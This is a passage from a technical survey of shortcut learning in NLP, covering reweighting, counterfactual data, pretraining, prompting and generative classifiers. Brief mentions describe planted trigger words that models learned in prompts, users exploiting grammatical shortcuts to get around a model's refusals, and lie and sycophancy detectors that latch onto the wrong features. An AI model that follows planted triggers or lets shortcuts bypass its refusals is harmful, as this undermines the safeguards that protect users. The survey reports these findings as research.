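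$$\frac{\sum_i q_i\,\mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ contains } j \text{ and } y_i = y]}{\sum_i q_i\,\mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ contains } j]} = \frac{1}{K}$$

For each word, the examples containing it should have their total weight split equally among the labels. The conditions cover nearly all words that occur in at least 100 training examples. For SNLI, 3,866 words and three labels give 11,598 conditions. Every sentence pair contains many words, so changing its weight affects many conditions at once.

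An exact solution may not exist, so they minimized the sum of squared deviations from $1/K$. To keep the weights positive and make them add up to one, they set $q_i = e^{u_i}/\sum_k e^{u_k}$ and optimized the $u_i$ without constraints. In training, they multiplied each example's loss by $q_i$ times the number of examples, so an example with average weight keeps its original loss.

The table shows the average distance between a label's actual share and its expected share, before and after reweighting. A value of 0.057 means the shares differ by 5.7 percentage points on average. The last two columns give the same measure for 200 randomly chosen pairs of adjacent words, which the search was not designed to balance.

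| Dataset | Words | Words, before | Words, after | Pairs, before | Pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |
| MNLI | 6,854 | 0.022 | 0.084 | – | – |

Reweighting removed about 70% of the average imbalance in QNLI and QQP but only 30% in SNLI. The imbalance fell more clearly for the most biased words in SNLI, although the search did not specifically target them.

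On MNLI, the imbalance almost quadrupled. Serrano and colleagues point out that it was very low to begin with, so there was little to gain. That doesn't explain the rise, because equal weights were an option and would have kept the imbalance at 0.022. Most likely the search ended at a poor solution, though it also minimized squared deviations while the table reports absolute ones, and the two can differ somewhat. The researchers left MNLI out of the remaining experiments.

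### Testing the trained models for bias

To test whether a model had learned the word correlations, Serrano and colleagues compared its accuracy on two sets of test examples. They took the 50 words most strongly linked to each label, leaving out very common words such as "the". One set contained examples where such a word appeared with its usual label, and the other contained examples where it appeared with a different label. An example with several of these words could be in both sets.

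If the model hasn't learned the correlations, it should be about equally accurate on the usual and unusual examples. A permutation test calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if chance alone decided which answers were correct. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 usual examples right but only 10 of 20 unusual ones. If we distribute the 100 correct answers at random over the 120 examples, the probability that at least 90 land in the usual set is about 0.0001, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

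The table gives these probabilities for models trained with equal weights and with the balancing weights. For RoBERTa-large, a pretrained model, it shows the largest probability from three runs, which is the weakest evidence of bias. Serrano and colleagues trained the LSTM, an older type of network, from scratch on the dataset alone, once per setting, so any bias it has must come from the dataset.

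| Model | Dataset | Equal weights | Balancing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | SNLI | $2 \times 10^{-23}$ | $3 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| RoBERTa-large | QNLI | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa-large | QQP | $2 \times 10^{-17}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| LSTM | SNLI | $6 \times 10^{-83}$ | $2 \times 10^{-75}$ |
| LSTM | QNLI | $3 \times 10^{-61}$ | $2 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| LSTM | QQP | about $10^{-638}$ | about $10^{-762}$ |

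After reweighting, the evidence of bias weakened in five of the six cases but stayed overwhelming in most of them. In the sixth, the LSTM on QQP, it grew stronger. Only RoBERTa-large on QNLI showed no significant bias in any run. QNLI had the best-balanced words after reweighting, and the evidence of bias had been weak from the start.

These numbers measure how certain the bias is, not how large, so they would be far smaller with ten times as many test examples and the same accuracies. The test also assumes that the two sets are equally difficult, which is doubtful. The photo captions in SNLI rarely reveal what someone's favorite thing is, so a hypothesis with the word "favorite" is almost always neutral. Serrano and colleagues suspect that some examples with an unusual label are of lower quality. If so, even a model that ignored single words would do worse on them.

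They also suggest that the reweighted data lack variety. An exception weighted 300 times as heavily as other examples is still one sentence, so the data contain few different uses of a word with an unusual label. Long training may have added to the problem. They trained RoBERTa-large for 15 passes, and the effect of weights can fade once a network fits its training data.

### Balanced words, unbalanced pairs

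Another of their explanations is that the model can learn the old correlations from word pairs, which became less balanced in all three datasets. In an invented example with two labels, "nobody" and "sleeping" each suggest a contradiction when one appears without the other, but "Nobody is sleeping" is true of many photos.

| Hypothesis contains | Label | Examples | Weight of each | Total weight |
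|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody" only | contradiction | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| "sleeping" only | contradiction | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| both words | contradiction | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| both words | no contradiction | 10 | 3 | 30 |

With equal weights, 75% of the examples with "nobody" are contradictions, as are 75% of those with "sleeping". Examples with both words are evenly split, 10 to 10. The weights in the table balance each word at 30 to 30, but they put 75% of the pair's weight on "no contradiction". Any weights that balance each word will skew the pair this way unless the examples with only "nobody" have zero weight, because the last row has to outweigh the third by the total weight of those examples. A model that uses both words can also still learn that "nobody" without "sleeping" always means contradiction.

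This probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Some of it may be noise, because uneven weights let a few heavily weighted examples dominate the figures for a rare pair. In QQP, the imbalance of pairs was already high before reweighting and hardly changed.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that the same problem recurs with longer and longer combinations of words. Its toy dataset labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the data are balanced for single words. A model can still memorize the four phrases without learning what "not" does. It would then misread "not very good" and have to guess the label of "good".

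To balance the pairs too, we would have to add each phrase again with the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn. In general, if a dataset is balanced for every combination of words up to the length of its longest text, the text doesn't help predict the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing could remove the shortcuts and still leave the task learnable.

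They also doubt that we should want to reach that point. People leave most of what they mean unsaid, and readers fill in the gaps with what is usually true. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and elephants are usually taller than zebras. These correlations don't always hold, so they are spurious by the strict definition. But a model trained on data without such correlations would lack a sensible default when the text doesn't settle the matter. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, where a default does harm.

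Relying on defaults can also make a model overconfident. They gave a sentiment model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or criticism. The model called it positive with 99.99% confidence, probably because of "great" and "surprise". They suggest that models should be able to decline to answer in such cases, and that training data should include more negation, sarcasm and metaphor.

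Their argument is strongest against perfect balance. They accept that partial balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalization. But it doesn't provide a way to tell which correlations to remove.

### When a correlation says little about the cause

Counting words can't show which correlations are spurious, as Eisenstein (2022) shows in *Informativeness and Invariance* with simple restaurant reviews such as "the pizza was delicious". He distinguishes two properties. A word is informative if its presence changes the probability of a label. A label is invariant to a word if replacing only that word leaves the label unchanged.

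If the reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, the word "pizza" is informative because it makes a positive review more likely. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" doesn't change the label, since "the sushi was delicious" is just as positive as "the pizza was delicious". This correlation is worth removing because it may disappear or reverse with different reviewers.

A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose half of the positive reviews say "was delicious" and half say "wasn't disappointing", while the negative reviews are split evenly between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". None of these words predicts the label by itself, but swapping any one for its opposite, such as "was" for "wasn't", reverses it.

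Balance of this kind is very unlikely in real text. If 90% of the positive reviews say "was delicious", then "delicious" is uninformative only if 90% of the negative ones say "wasn't delicious". People don't write like that, even when the data is collected without bias. Gardner and colleagues' test will therefore flag many words linked to a label only because of how people normally write. Eisenstein concludes that finding the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the task, for instance that the sentiment of a film review shouldn't depend on who acts in the film.

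### Irrelevant and necessary features

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn this into a classification of features and test what it means for debiasing. They use two probabilities from the theory of causation:

$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y_{\text{without } x} \neq y \mid x \text{ present},\, Y = y\big)$$

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y_{\text{with } x} = y \mid x \text{ absent},\, Y \neq y\big)$$

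The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an example with feature $x$ and label $y$ would lose that label if we replaced $x$ with something else that fits. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that an example with neither $x$ nor $y$ would get label $y$ if we added $x$. Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious if its PS is low.

"Titanic" in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. It is an irrelevant feature because swapping in another title doesn't change the sentiment, even if reviews of famous films are mostly positive. "Not" in an NLI hypothesis can be necessary for the label. If the premise says that a sum grows over time, "The differential will not grow" contradicts it, but removing "not" removes the contradiction. The word isn't sufficient, since many sentences with "not" contradict nothing. Word overlap is necessary in the same sense.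 "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the hypothesis breaks the entailment.

Most well-known shortcuts in NLI rely on necessary features, so a good model can't ignore those features. It has to learn, for example, how "not" combines with other words, and some combinations, such as double negation, are rare in the training data. Reweighting the data to break the correlation between "not" and contradiction gives these rare cases more influence but doesn't add new ones.

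Joshi and colleagues tested this by training RoBERTa-large on one group of MNLI pairs and testing it on another. Their irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to some hypotheses. Their necessary feature was word overlap, which they used to split pairs into high-overlap and low-overlap groups. Labels were balanced within each training group, so the feature did not predict the label. Models trained with or without "!!" did about equally well on both groups. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially on entailments.

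The gap probably arises because the two groups require different knowledge. High-overlap pairs may require only knowing that, for example, "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same, while low-overlap pairs may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. However, the test is harsher than ordinary balancing because the training data contained no low-overlap pairs. It shows that removing a correlation doesn't make a model perform equally well on both groups, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be after training on both.

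They also tried to erase the features from the trained model's internal vectors, using a method that repeatedly removes whatever a linear classifier can use to detect them. Erasing "!!" had little effect on accuracy, but erasing word overlap caused a large drop in accuracy on the minority examples, presumably because it also removed information the model needs for the task.

This helps explain why Mendelson and Belinkov found word overlap easier to extract from debiased models, since a model can't interpret "not good" without representing "not". On their compression measure, where higher scores mean easier extraction, overlap scored 3.5 after plain training and 4.2 after training with a product of experts. Debiased models can also retain irrelevant features such as "!!". Deleting examples to balance the labels lowered the score for "!!" from 47.6 to 10.2, but the product of experts lowered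 it only to 42.9, and the debiased focal loss raised it slightly, to 48.5.

### Two test sets, two answers

Necessary features also make it harder to measure how much a model relies on a shortcut. If a feature is irrelevant, such as a film title, we can replace it with another and see whether the prediction changes. Removing a necessary feature such as "not" often changes the correct label too, so a changed prediction doesn't show that the model relied on a shortcut. We can instead keep the feature and change the label, as HANS does with word overlap, but this requires changing something else in the sentence, which may itself cause the model to fail.

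Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with ordinary MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words also occur in the premise, and BERT did much better on the MNLI pairs. On HANS, RoBERTa-large was right on 99.9% of the entailment pairs and 56.2% of the non-entailment pairs, a gap of 43.7 points. On the MNLI pairs, it scored 97.1% and 93.6%, a gap of 3.5 points.

The two sets support opposite conclusions about the same model. Part of the larger gap, on HANS, probably reflects unfamiliar constructions such as "Probably the artists saw the authors". The smaller gap, on the MNLI pairs, may understate the model's reliance on word overlap, because these pairs come from the same source as the training data and share its other shortcuts, such as the negated premises that mark many exceptions to the overlap rule. Neither gap cleanly measures reliance on word overlap, and a gain on HANS may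 partly come from better handling of unusual sentences.

### Changing the data instead of the weights

If the main problem is too little variety, adding new examples should help more than reweighting existing ones. People can create them by editing existing examples just enough to change the label, but the results have been mixed. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that such edited examples were no more useful than the same number of ordinary ones and could make models less robust on challenge examples.

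*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains why training on edited examples can fail to help. For example, when a premise mentions two children eating pizza, an editor might change "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis. The edited pair differs from the original only in the verb, so a model learns that only the verb matters and may miss the contradiction when a hypothesis mentions three children. Joshi and He prove that, in a simple linear model, editing only some of the relevant features can be worse than not editing at all.

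They saw the same effect in real data. They trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI examples plus 700 edited versions in which people had only inserted words. On test pairs with the same kind of edit, this model scored 79.3%, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. When the edits added or removed a negation, it scored 55.0%, while the ordinary model scored 69.3%. Mixing more kinds of edit into a training set of the same size improved accuracy on MNLI, which neither model had seen in training.

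The advantage of edited data over ordinary data disappeared beyond about 2,000 examples and depended on the model. BERT scored higher on MNLI with edited data than with ordinary data (60.2% vs. 59.7%), but the better-pretrained RoBERTa scored lower (70.0% vs. 73.8%).

The edits even strengthened known shortcuts. Editors often created contradictions by adding a negation, so negation words became a better predictor of the contradiction label. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but no contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. Gardner and colleagues' theory suggests that, to avoid such side effects, edits should change the label only about half the time. They looked at two sets of expert edits. In a set of yes-or-no questions, edits involving a typical word changed the label 43% of the time, and the edited data had almost no significant word correlations. In a set of film reviews,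 the edits always changed the label, and the correlations were no weaker than before.

Language models can also write the new examples. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used one to make looser edits to film reviews. Training with these edits worked better than training with human edits on most sentiment tests from other sources, but worse on human-edited test reviews.

In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) generated whole NLI examples with GPT-2 and filtered them using the z-statistic. The filter builds a dataset in batches. Before each batch, it finds the features most strongly linked to each label in the data accepted so far, and rejects any new example that pairs one of them with that label. The features include single words, word pairs, length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only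 model, so the filter covers some of the pairs that Serrano and colleagues' weights left out.

When Wu and colleagues trained the generator on SNLI in the usual way, it learned the shortcuts too, and the filter rejected about 85% of its output. They therefore trained it further to avoid the kinds of example that the filter rejects. They also discarded examples if RoBERTa-large, trained on the original data, had low confidence in the label.

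The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy after training on different versions of MNLI. "MNLI-hard" contains the test pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong.

| Training | MNLI | MNLI-hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 84.1 | 75.9 | 54.4 |
| Original plus filtered new data | 85.1 | 78.6 | 62.6 |
| Filtered original plus filtered new data | 83.4 | 79.2 | 67.7 |
| Product of experts, original data | 84.7 | 77.5 | 63.4 |
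| Product of experts, original plus filtered new data | 85.4 | 80.0 | 68.8 |

Adding filtered data improved all three scores, while most of the reweighting methods lowered accuracy on ordinary MNLI. Combining the filtered data with a product of experts worked better than either alone. On a separate collection of adversarial NLI tests, the fully filtered data raised average accuracy from 71.2% to 75.4%.

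The gain on HANS looks larger than it is, because plain BERT scores higher in most other studies (about 62%) than the baseline here. The final 67.7% is about what reweighting and the product of experts had reached before, and it varied by several points between runs. The new datasets were also almost twice as large as the original. RoBERTa-large helped select the examples, so BERT may have benefited from a stronger model. That would fit the results across five tests, where the new data raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points for RoBERTa-base but only 1.2 for the stronger RoBERTa-large.

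## Pretrained and generative models used as classifiers

Switching to a better-pretrained model can raise accuracy on a challenge set more than reweighting does. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020), RoBERTa-large trained on MNLI in the ordinary way scored 77.1% on HANS. Most reweighting methods had brought BERT to between 66% and 70%.

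The table gives their percentage accuracies, averaged over five runs. BERT-large has about three times as many parameters as BERT-base. The RoBERTa models have the same architecture as the BERT models but were pretrained on ten times as much text. Guessing would score 50% on HANS.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
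| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

On HANS, each improvement in pretraining or size improved performance without reducing accuracy on MNLI. Similarly, Ravuru and Srivastava found that several cues for contradiction changed BERT's predictions but not RoBERTa's. On PAWS, however, the pretrained models did no better than a model without pretraining.

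### Learning from a few hundred exceptions

Tu and colleagues argue that pretraining helps because it lets a model learn more from the minority examples in the task data. In MNLI, they found 727 pairs without entailment in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, presumably because they matched words differently.) In QQP, they found 247 pairs of questions that use exactly the same words but differ in meaning.

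To test this, they ranked the MNLI pairs without entailment by word overlap and removed more and more of them, starting with those that overlapped most. Accuracy on HANS fell for every model. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models were close to guessing, like the models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large was slightly more robust than the others. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect.

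So pretraining did not give these models a general understanding of word order that they could apply to HANS without examples. But 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 exact exceptions. Removing those 25,000 pairs also makes word overlap a more reliable sign of entailment in the remaining data, so some of the decline may come from a stronger shortcut, not only from missing examples.

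The same explanation can account for the poor results on PAWS if its exceptions are harder to learn from. Tu and colleagues trained the models on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set. All the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and the two sentences in a pair often differ only in the order of two words. A few hundred examples of this kind are probably too few to learn from.

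Minority examples also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. This is compatible with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that Group DRO needs early stopping, because long training makes example weights less effective but gives an unweighted model more time to learn the exceptions. Longer training doesn't help with every shortcut, though, as Sagawa and colleagues' results for negation show.

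### Help from related tasks

When exceptions are scarce, training on related datasets at the same time (multi-task training) can help. The datasets share the pretrained network, but each has its own output layer. Tu and colleagues added SNLI, QQP and PAWS when training for MNLI, and MNLI, SNLI and HANS when training for QQP.

On PAWS, this raised BERT's accuracy from 36.1% to 45.9% and RoBERTa-base's from 42.6% to 51.7%, with no loss on QQP. These gains are large, but 51.7% is still only about what guessing would give. BERT improved from 62.5% to 68.2% on HANS, about as much as with reweighting, but lost 0.8 points on MNLI. RoBERTa-base didn't improve on HANS.

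The added challenge sets seem to have done little to teach the models to avoid the shortcut. Leaving HANS out of the training for QQP lowered BERT's PAWS score by only 0.6 points, while leaving out MNLI lowered it by 3.6. The exceptions in QQP itself mattered more. When Tu and colleagues removed 228 of them, the PAWS score fell to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% after they removed as many random pairs. Removing the 727 exceptions from MNLI made little difference. The related tasks therefore seem to help mainly by improving what the model learns from the exceptions in its own task.

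### Shortcuts in prompts

A large language model can do a classification task without being trained on it. The user describes the task in a prompt, often with a few solved examples, which is called in-context learning. Since the model's parameters don't change, there is no training loss to reweight.

Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, compared this approach with fine-tuned RoBERTa. They prompted LLaMA and Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, with examples from either ordinary datasets such as MNLI or challenge sets for the same tasks, then tested each model on the challenge sets. The source of the examples made a large difference to RoBERTa but little to the prompted models, although the prompted models were less accurate overall. One likely reason the source mattered less in prompts is that a handful of MNLI pairs is too few to reveal most of the dataset's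 correlations.

Prompted models can still learn a shortcut that the examples make obvious. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) reports that models learned to associate planted trigger words with a label, even when few of the examples contained the trigger. A writing style also worked as a trigger. According to the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), label frequency can also mislead models. If "A" is the most common answer among the examples, a model is more likely to answer "A" when "B" is correct.

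### Current models on sentences without nouns

A large language model may also have learned shortcuts before anyone prompts it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight models by deleting all the nouns from NLI pairs. A person often can't tell what follows from such a pair, so a model that still does well must be using something else. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives:

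$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{changed}} - c}{s_{\text{intact}} - c}$$

Here $s$ is accuracy on the changed or intact pairs, and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. OLMo 3 32B scored 89.3% on intact MNLI pairs and kept 70% of its advantage over guessing when the nouns were removed, so it still got about 72% of the changed pairs right.

The models may have scored high because they had seen MNLI during pretraining and recognized the pairs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore also built new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, either in the style of MNLI (168 pairs) or under instructions that ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions (148 pairs). Volunteers checked the labels. The table shows $R$ without nouns. ANLI is an NLI dataset whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models, which leaves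 fewer cues.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New, MNLI style | New, without cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |

All eight models kept more of their advantage on the new pairs in MNLI's style than on the new pairs without cues, and they cannot have memorized either kind. When every word except nouns and verbs was removed, including words such as "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept more of their advantage on the pairs without cues. The models can evidently answer using the same cues that fastText used in 2018.

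But the models may not depend on these cues when they have the full sentences. On the intact new pairs, they scored 98–100% in MNLI's style and 93–98% without cues, a difference of one to five points per model. This difference may have other causes, since the hypotheses without cues were also longer. The new pairs are also easy, because the researchers kept only those whose labels volunteers confirmed, usually one volunteer per pair.

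Some of the loss without nouns comes from a model's tendency to repeat one answer rather than from missing information. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI pairs without nouns, and correcting for this tendency raised its $R$ from 22 to 49. The figures for Grok 4.7 and Mistral Large 3 don't include this correction, so they aren't fully comparable with the others.

### Reasoning before answering

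Of the eight models, Grok 4.7 was the only one that reasoned before answering and the only one that did almost as well on ANLI as on MNLI without nouns. This is only one model, tested on 400 pairs per dataset, but other tests also suggest that reasoning weakens some shortcuts.

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests whether models use a sentence's structure or rely on what sounds plausible. On easy questions about complex sentences, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy by 48.9 points when the sentence was implausible and 13.7 when it was plausible, narrowing the gap by 35 points. For Gemini and DeepSeek, reasoning helped more with plausible sentences. On hard questions about equally complex sentences, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from below 20% to only about 60%.

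On multiple-choice questions, a model can take a different shortcut and pick the option that looks familiar. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) deleted the correct option and made "none of the above" the right answer. Accuracy on science questions dropped sharply across models, and step-by-step reasoning recovered only part of the loss. Reasoning helped more on mathematics questions, at least for several models, including Qwen2.5 and OLMo 3.

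*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) describes a less visible shortcut, in which models associate a grammatical pattern with a subject area and do worse when the pattern appears in a different one. Users can exploit this to get around a model's refusals. The study included GPT-4o and Llama 4, but its explanation for their errors is speculative because their training data are not public. It did not test reasoning models.

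### Fine-tuning brings shortcuts back

Many classifiers are still fine-tuned language models, and these still learn spurious correlations. Sun and Troitskii (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models and a Gemma 3 model, with up to 7 billion parameters, in *Shortcuts in the Tail*. On CivilComments, MNLI, QQP and a fact-verification dataset, all three models were less accurate on examples where the shortcut failed.

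They also planted a marker in every negative film review and in no positive one. Before fine-tuning, a Qwen model classified about 87% of the test reviews correctly. After fine-tuning on the marked reviews, it was right on only about 51% of a test set in which the marker was uninformative. The model could already classify the reviews, but fine-tuning had replaced that ability with reliance on the marker.

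Sun and Troitskii propose removing part of what fine-tuning changed. For each weight matrix, they write the change as a sum of simple components, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Keeping only the largest 5–20% of the components reduced the accuracy gap between typical and minority examples by 23–68%, depending on the model and dataset, and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The proposed explanation is that the large components store most of the task and the small ones most of the shortcut. But some of the improvement may come from moving the model back towards its state before fine-tuning.

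The method needs no new training, and Sun and Troitskii say it needs no group labels either. However, they chose how many components to keep based on the largest reduction in the gap, which they could measure only with group labels. Just Train Twice also needs group labels to choose its settings.

### Which of two features a model prefers

The marked reviews contained no exceptions, so reweighting could not have helped. In such a case, what a model learns depends on which feature it favors. In 2026, researchers measured these preferences for 37 features of a text, including its language, its tone and whether it contains lies.

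In each test, Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, was trained on two classes that differed in two features at once. In one test, one class was code with Spanish text and the other was English prose. When the model was then tested on Spanish prose and code with English text, the results showed that it had learned to sort by language.

There were 663 workable pairs of features, and the researchers trained on both ways of combining each pair, which gave 1,326 contests. They measured the result of a contest as $d(A,B)$, the average log-odds with which the model followed feature $A$ instead of $B$. A value of 3, for instance, means odds of about 20 to 1. They then fitted one number $s$, the feature's strength, so that

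$$d(A,B) \approx s_A - s_B$$

This works like a chess rating, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. Strengths fitted on all pairs but one predicted the winner of the remaining pair 92.4% of the time. The same test on linear probes of the model's internal vectors gave 96.5%, though the probes ranked the features somewhat differently.

Spelling words with digits and writing in another language were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore easily learn some other difference between the true and false texts in its training data. Making the weaker feature more extreme, for example by turning every sentence into an absurd lie, shifted the fine-tuned model's log-odds by only 3.7 on average, too little to reverse a clear result.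 In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, these features were stronger, especially harmfulness.

Naming the intended feature in the training prompt and telling the model to ignore everything else worked better. The fine-tuned model moved towards that feature in most cases, and with the larger model this worked even for lying. The prompt had almost no effect on probes that averaged over the passage, so naming a feature seems to change the model's answer more than how it represents the text. Later work on open-ended tasks names the unwanted trait instead.

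The researchers also added exceptions to the training data. Their effect depended on the number of exceptions rather than their share of the data, which fits Tu and colleagues' finding that a few hundred can make a difference in a dataset of nearly 400,000. Training on one kind of exception didn't always teach the model to handle the other. After training on three of the four combinations of two features, the model followed the intended feature on the fourth in 69% of cases. It usually failed when the unwanted feature was much stronger than the intended one, mostly in cases where the intended feature was a safety-related behavior such as lying.

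These results should be treated as provisional, because AI systems carried out most of the experiments and the researchers did not review the code in detail. They described the project as somewhat below the standard of an interim update from a research training program. The lead researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The main worry was the training passages, which language models had written and labeled. The strengths were also less predictive when six features competed at once.

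### Modeling the text for each label

All the classifiers so far learn $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given the text. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, turn this around and learn $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of the text given a label. Their text model is an ordinary language model that predicts each word from the words before it, except that every training text starts with a special token for its label. To classify a new text $x_1, \dots, x_n$, they run the model once with each label token and choose the label that makes the text most probable:

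$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, y)$$

An ordinary classifier that has linked "nobody" with contradiction has almost nothing left to learn from the SNLI contradictions that contain the word. A generative classifier must still predict all the other words, so it can keep learning from these examples after it finds the shortcut. Li and colleagues confirmed the difference on CivilComments by measuring how strongly each example affected the parameter updates. The effect of typical examples soon vanished in the ordinary classifier, while in the generative one it stayed about the same for typical and minority examples throughout training.

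The generative classifier still learns the shortcut, but only as one term in the sum. If we split the 13 exceptions evenly between the other two classes, "nobody" is about 364 times as common in contradictions as in either of them. The word therefore adds about $\log 364 = 5.9$ to the score for contradiction relative to the other two, and the classifier can still choose another label if the rest of the pair favors it by more than that.

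Li and colleagues tested the approach on five datasets, using image-generating diffusion models for the four that contain images. Camelyon contains images of tissue samples, and its test images come from a hospital not seen in training. FMoW contains satellite images, and its test set covers later years. The table gives percentage accuracy on ordinary test data and on a harder test. The harder test is the new hospital for Camelyon, the worst region in the later years for FMoW, and the worst group for the other datasets. "Balanced" means drawing equally from each class.

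| Dataset | Plain, ordinary | Plain, harder | Balanced, harder | Generative, ordinary | Generative, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 95.2 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 27.5 | 26.1 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers did best on all five harder tests and also beat Just Train Twice. Li and colleagues chose all settings without group labels, which partly explains why the other methods did so much worse here than in their original papers.

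The results are least convincing on CivilComments, the only text dataset. The generative classifier scored about eight points higher than plain training in the worst group but almost eleven points lower on average. It beat class balancing by only 3.3 points. Part of its gain may come from a form of balancing, since the formula above treats both labels as equally likely even though fewer comments are toxic than non-toxic.

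Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch to keep the comparison fair. Balancing or reweighting had already brought pretrained BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments to around 70%, above the generative classifier's 61.4%. These experiments don't show whether a pretrained generative classifier would do better still.

Learning to model text isn't enough by itself to improve worst-group accuracy. Li and colleagues trained the same language model to predict the text first and then the label, by putting the label token at the end. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, about the same as when it was trained to predict only the label (35.7%). With the label token at the start, it was 61.4%. Tu and colleagues found that pretraining on far more text does help, so the amount and variety of the text probably matter too.

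Generative classifiers also do worse than ordinary classifiers in some settings. *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) traces the comparison back to a 1975 analysis of two linear methods, logistic regression and discriminant analysis. Li and colleagues compared the same two methods on artificial data with one reliable feature, one shortcut that was right 90% of the time and 1,024 noise features. Discriminant analysis, the generative method, put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands. But when they made the reliable feature vary four times as much within each class, discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression on both typical and minority examples.

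The generative method seems to give the most weight to whichever feature is most consistent within a class. That is a disadvantage if the shortcut is more consistent than the task features, which could well be the case in NLI, though Li and colleagues did not test it. Two sentences can contradict each other in many ways, but crowd workers used the same few words in many of the contradictions they wrote.

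## Reweighting in next-token prediction

A language model writes a text one token at a time, choosing each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. It trains on the same cross-entropy loss as a classifier, so weights are easy to add. If document $d$ consists of the tokens $x_{d,1}, x_{d,2}, \dots$, the weighted loss is

$$L = -\sum_d w_d \sum_t w_{d,t} \log p(x_{d,t} \mid x_{d,1}, \dots, x_{d,t-1})$$

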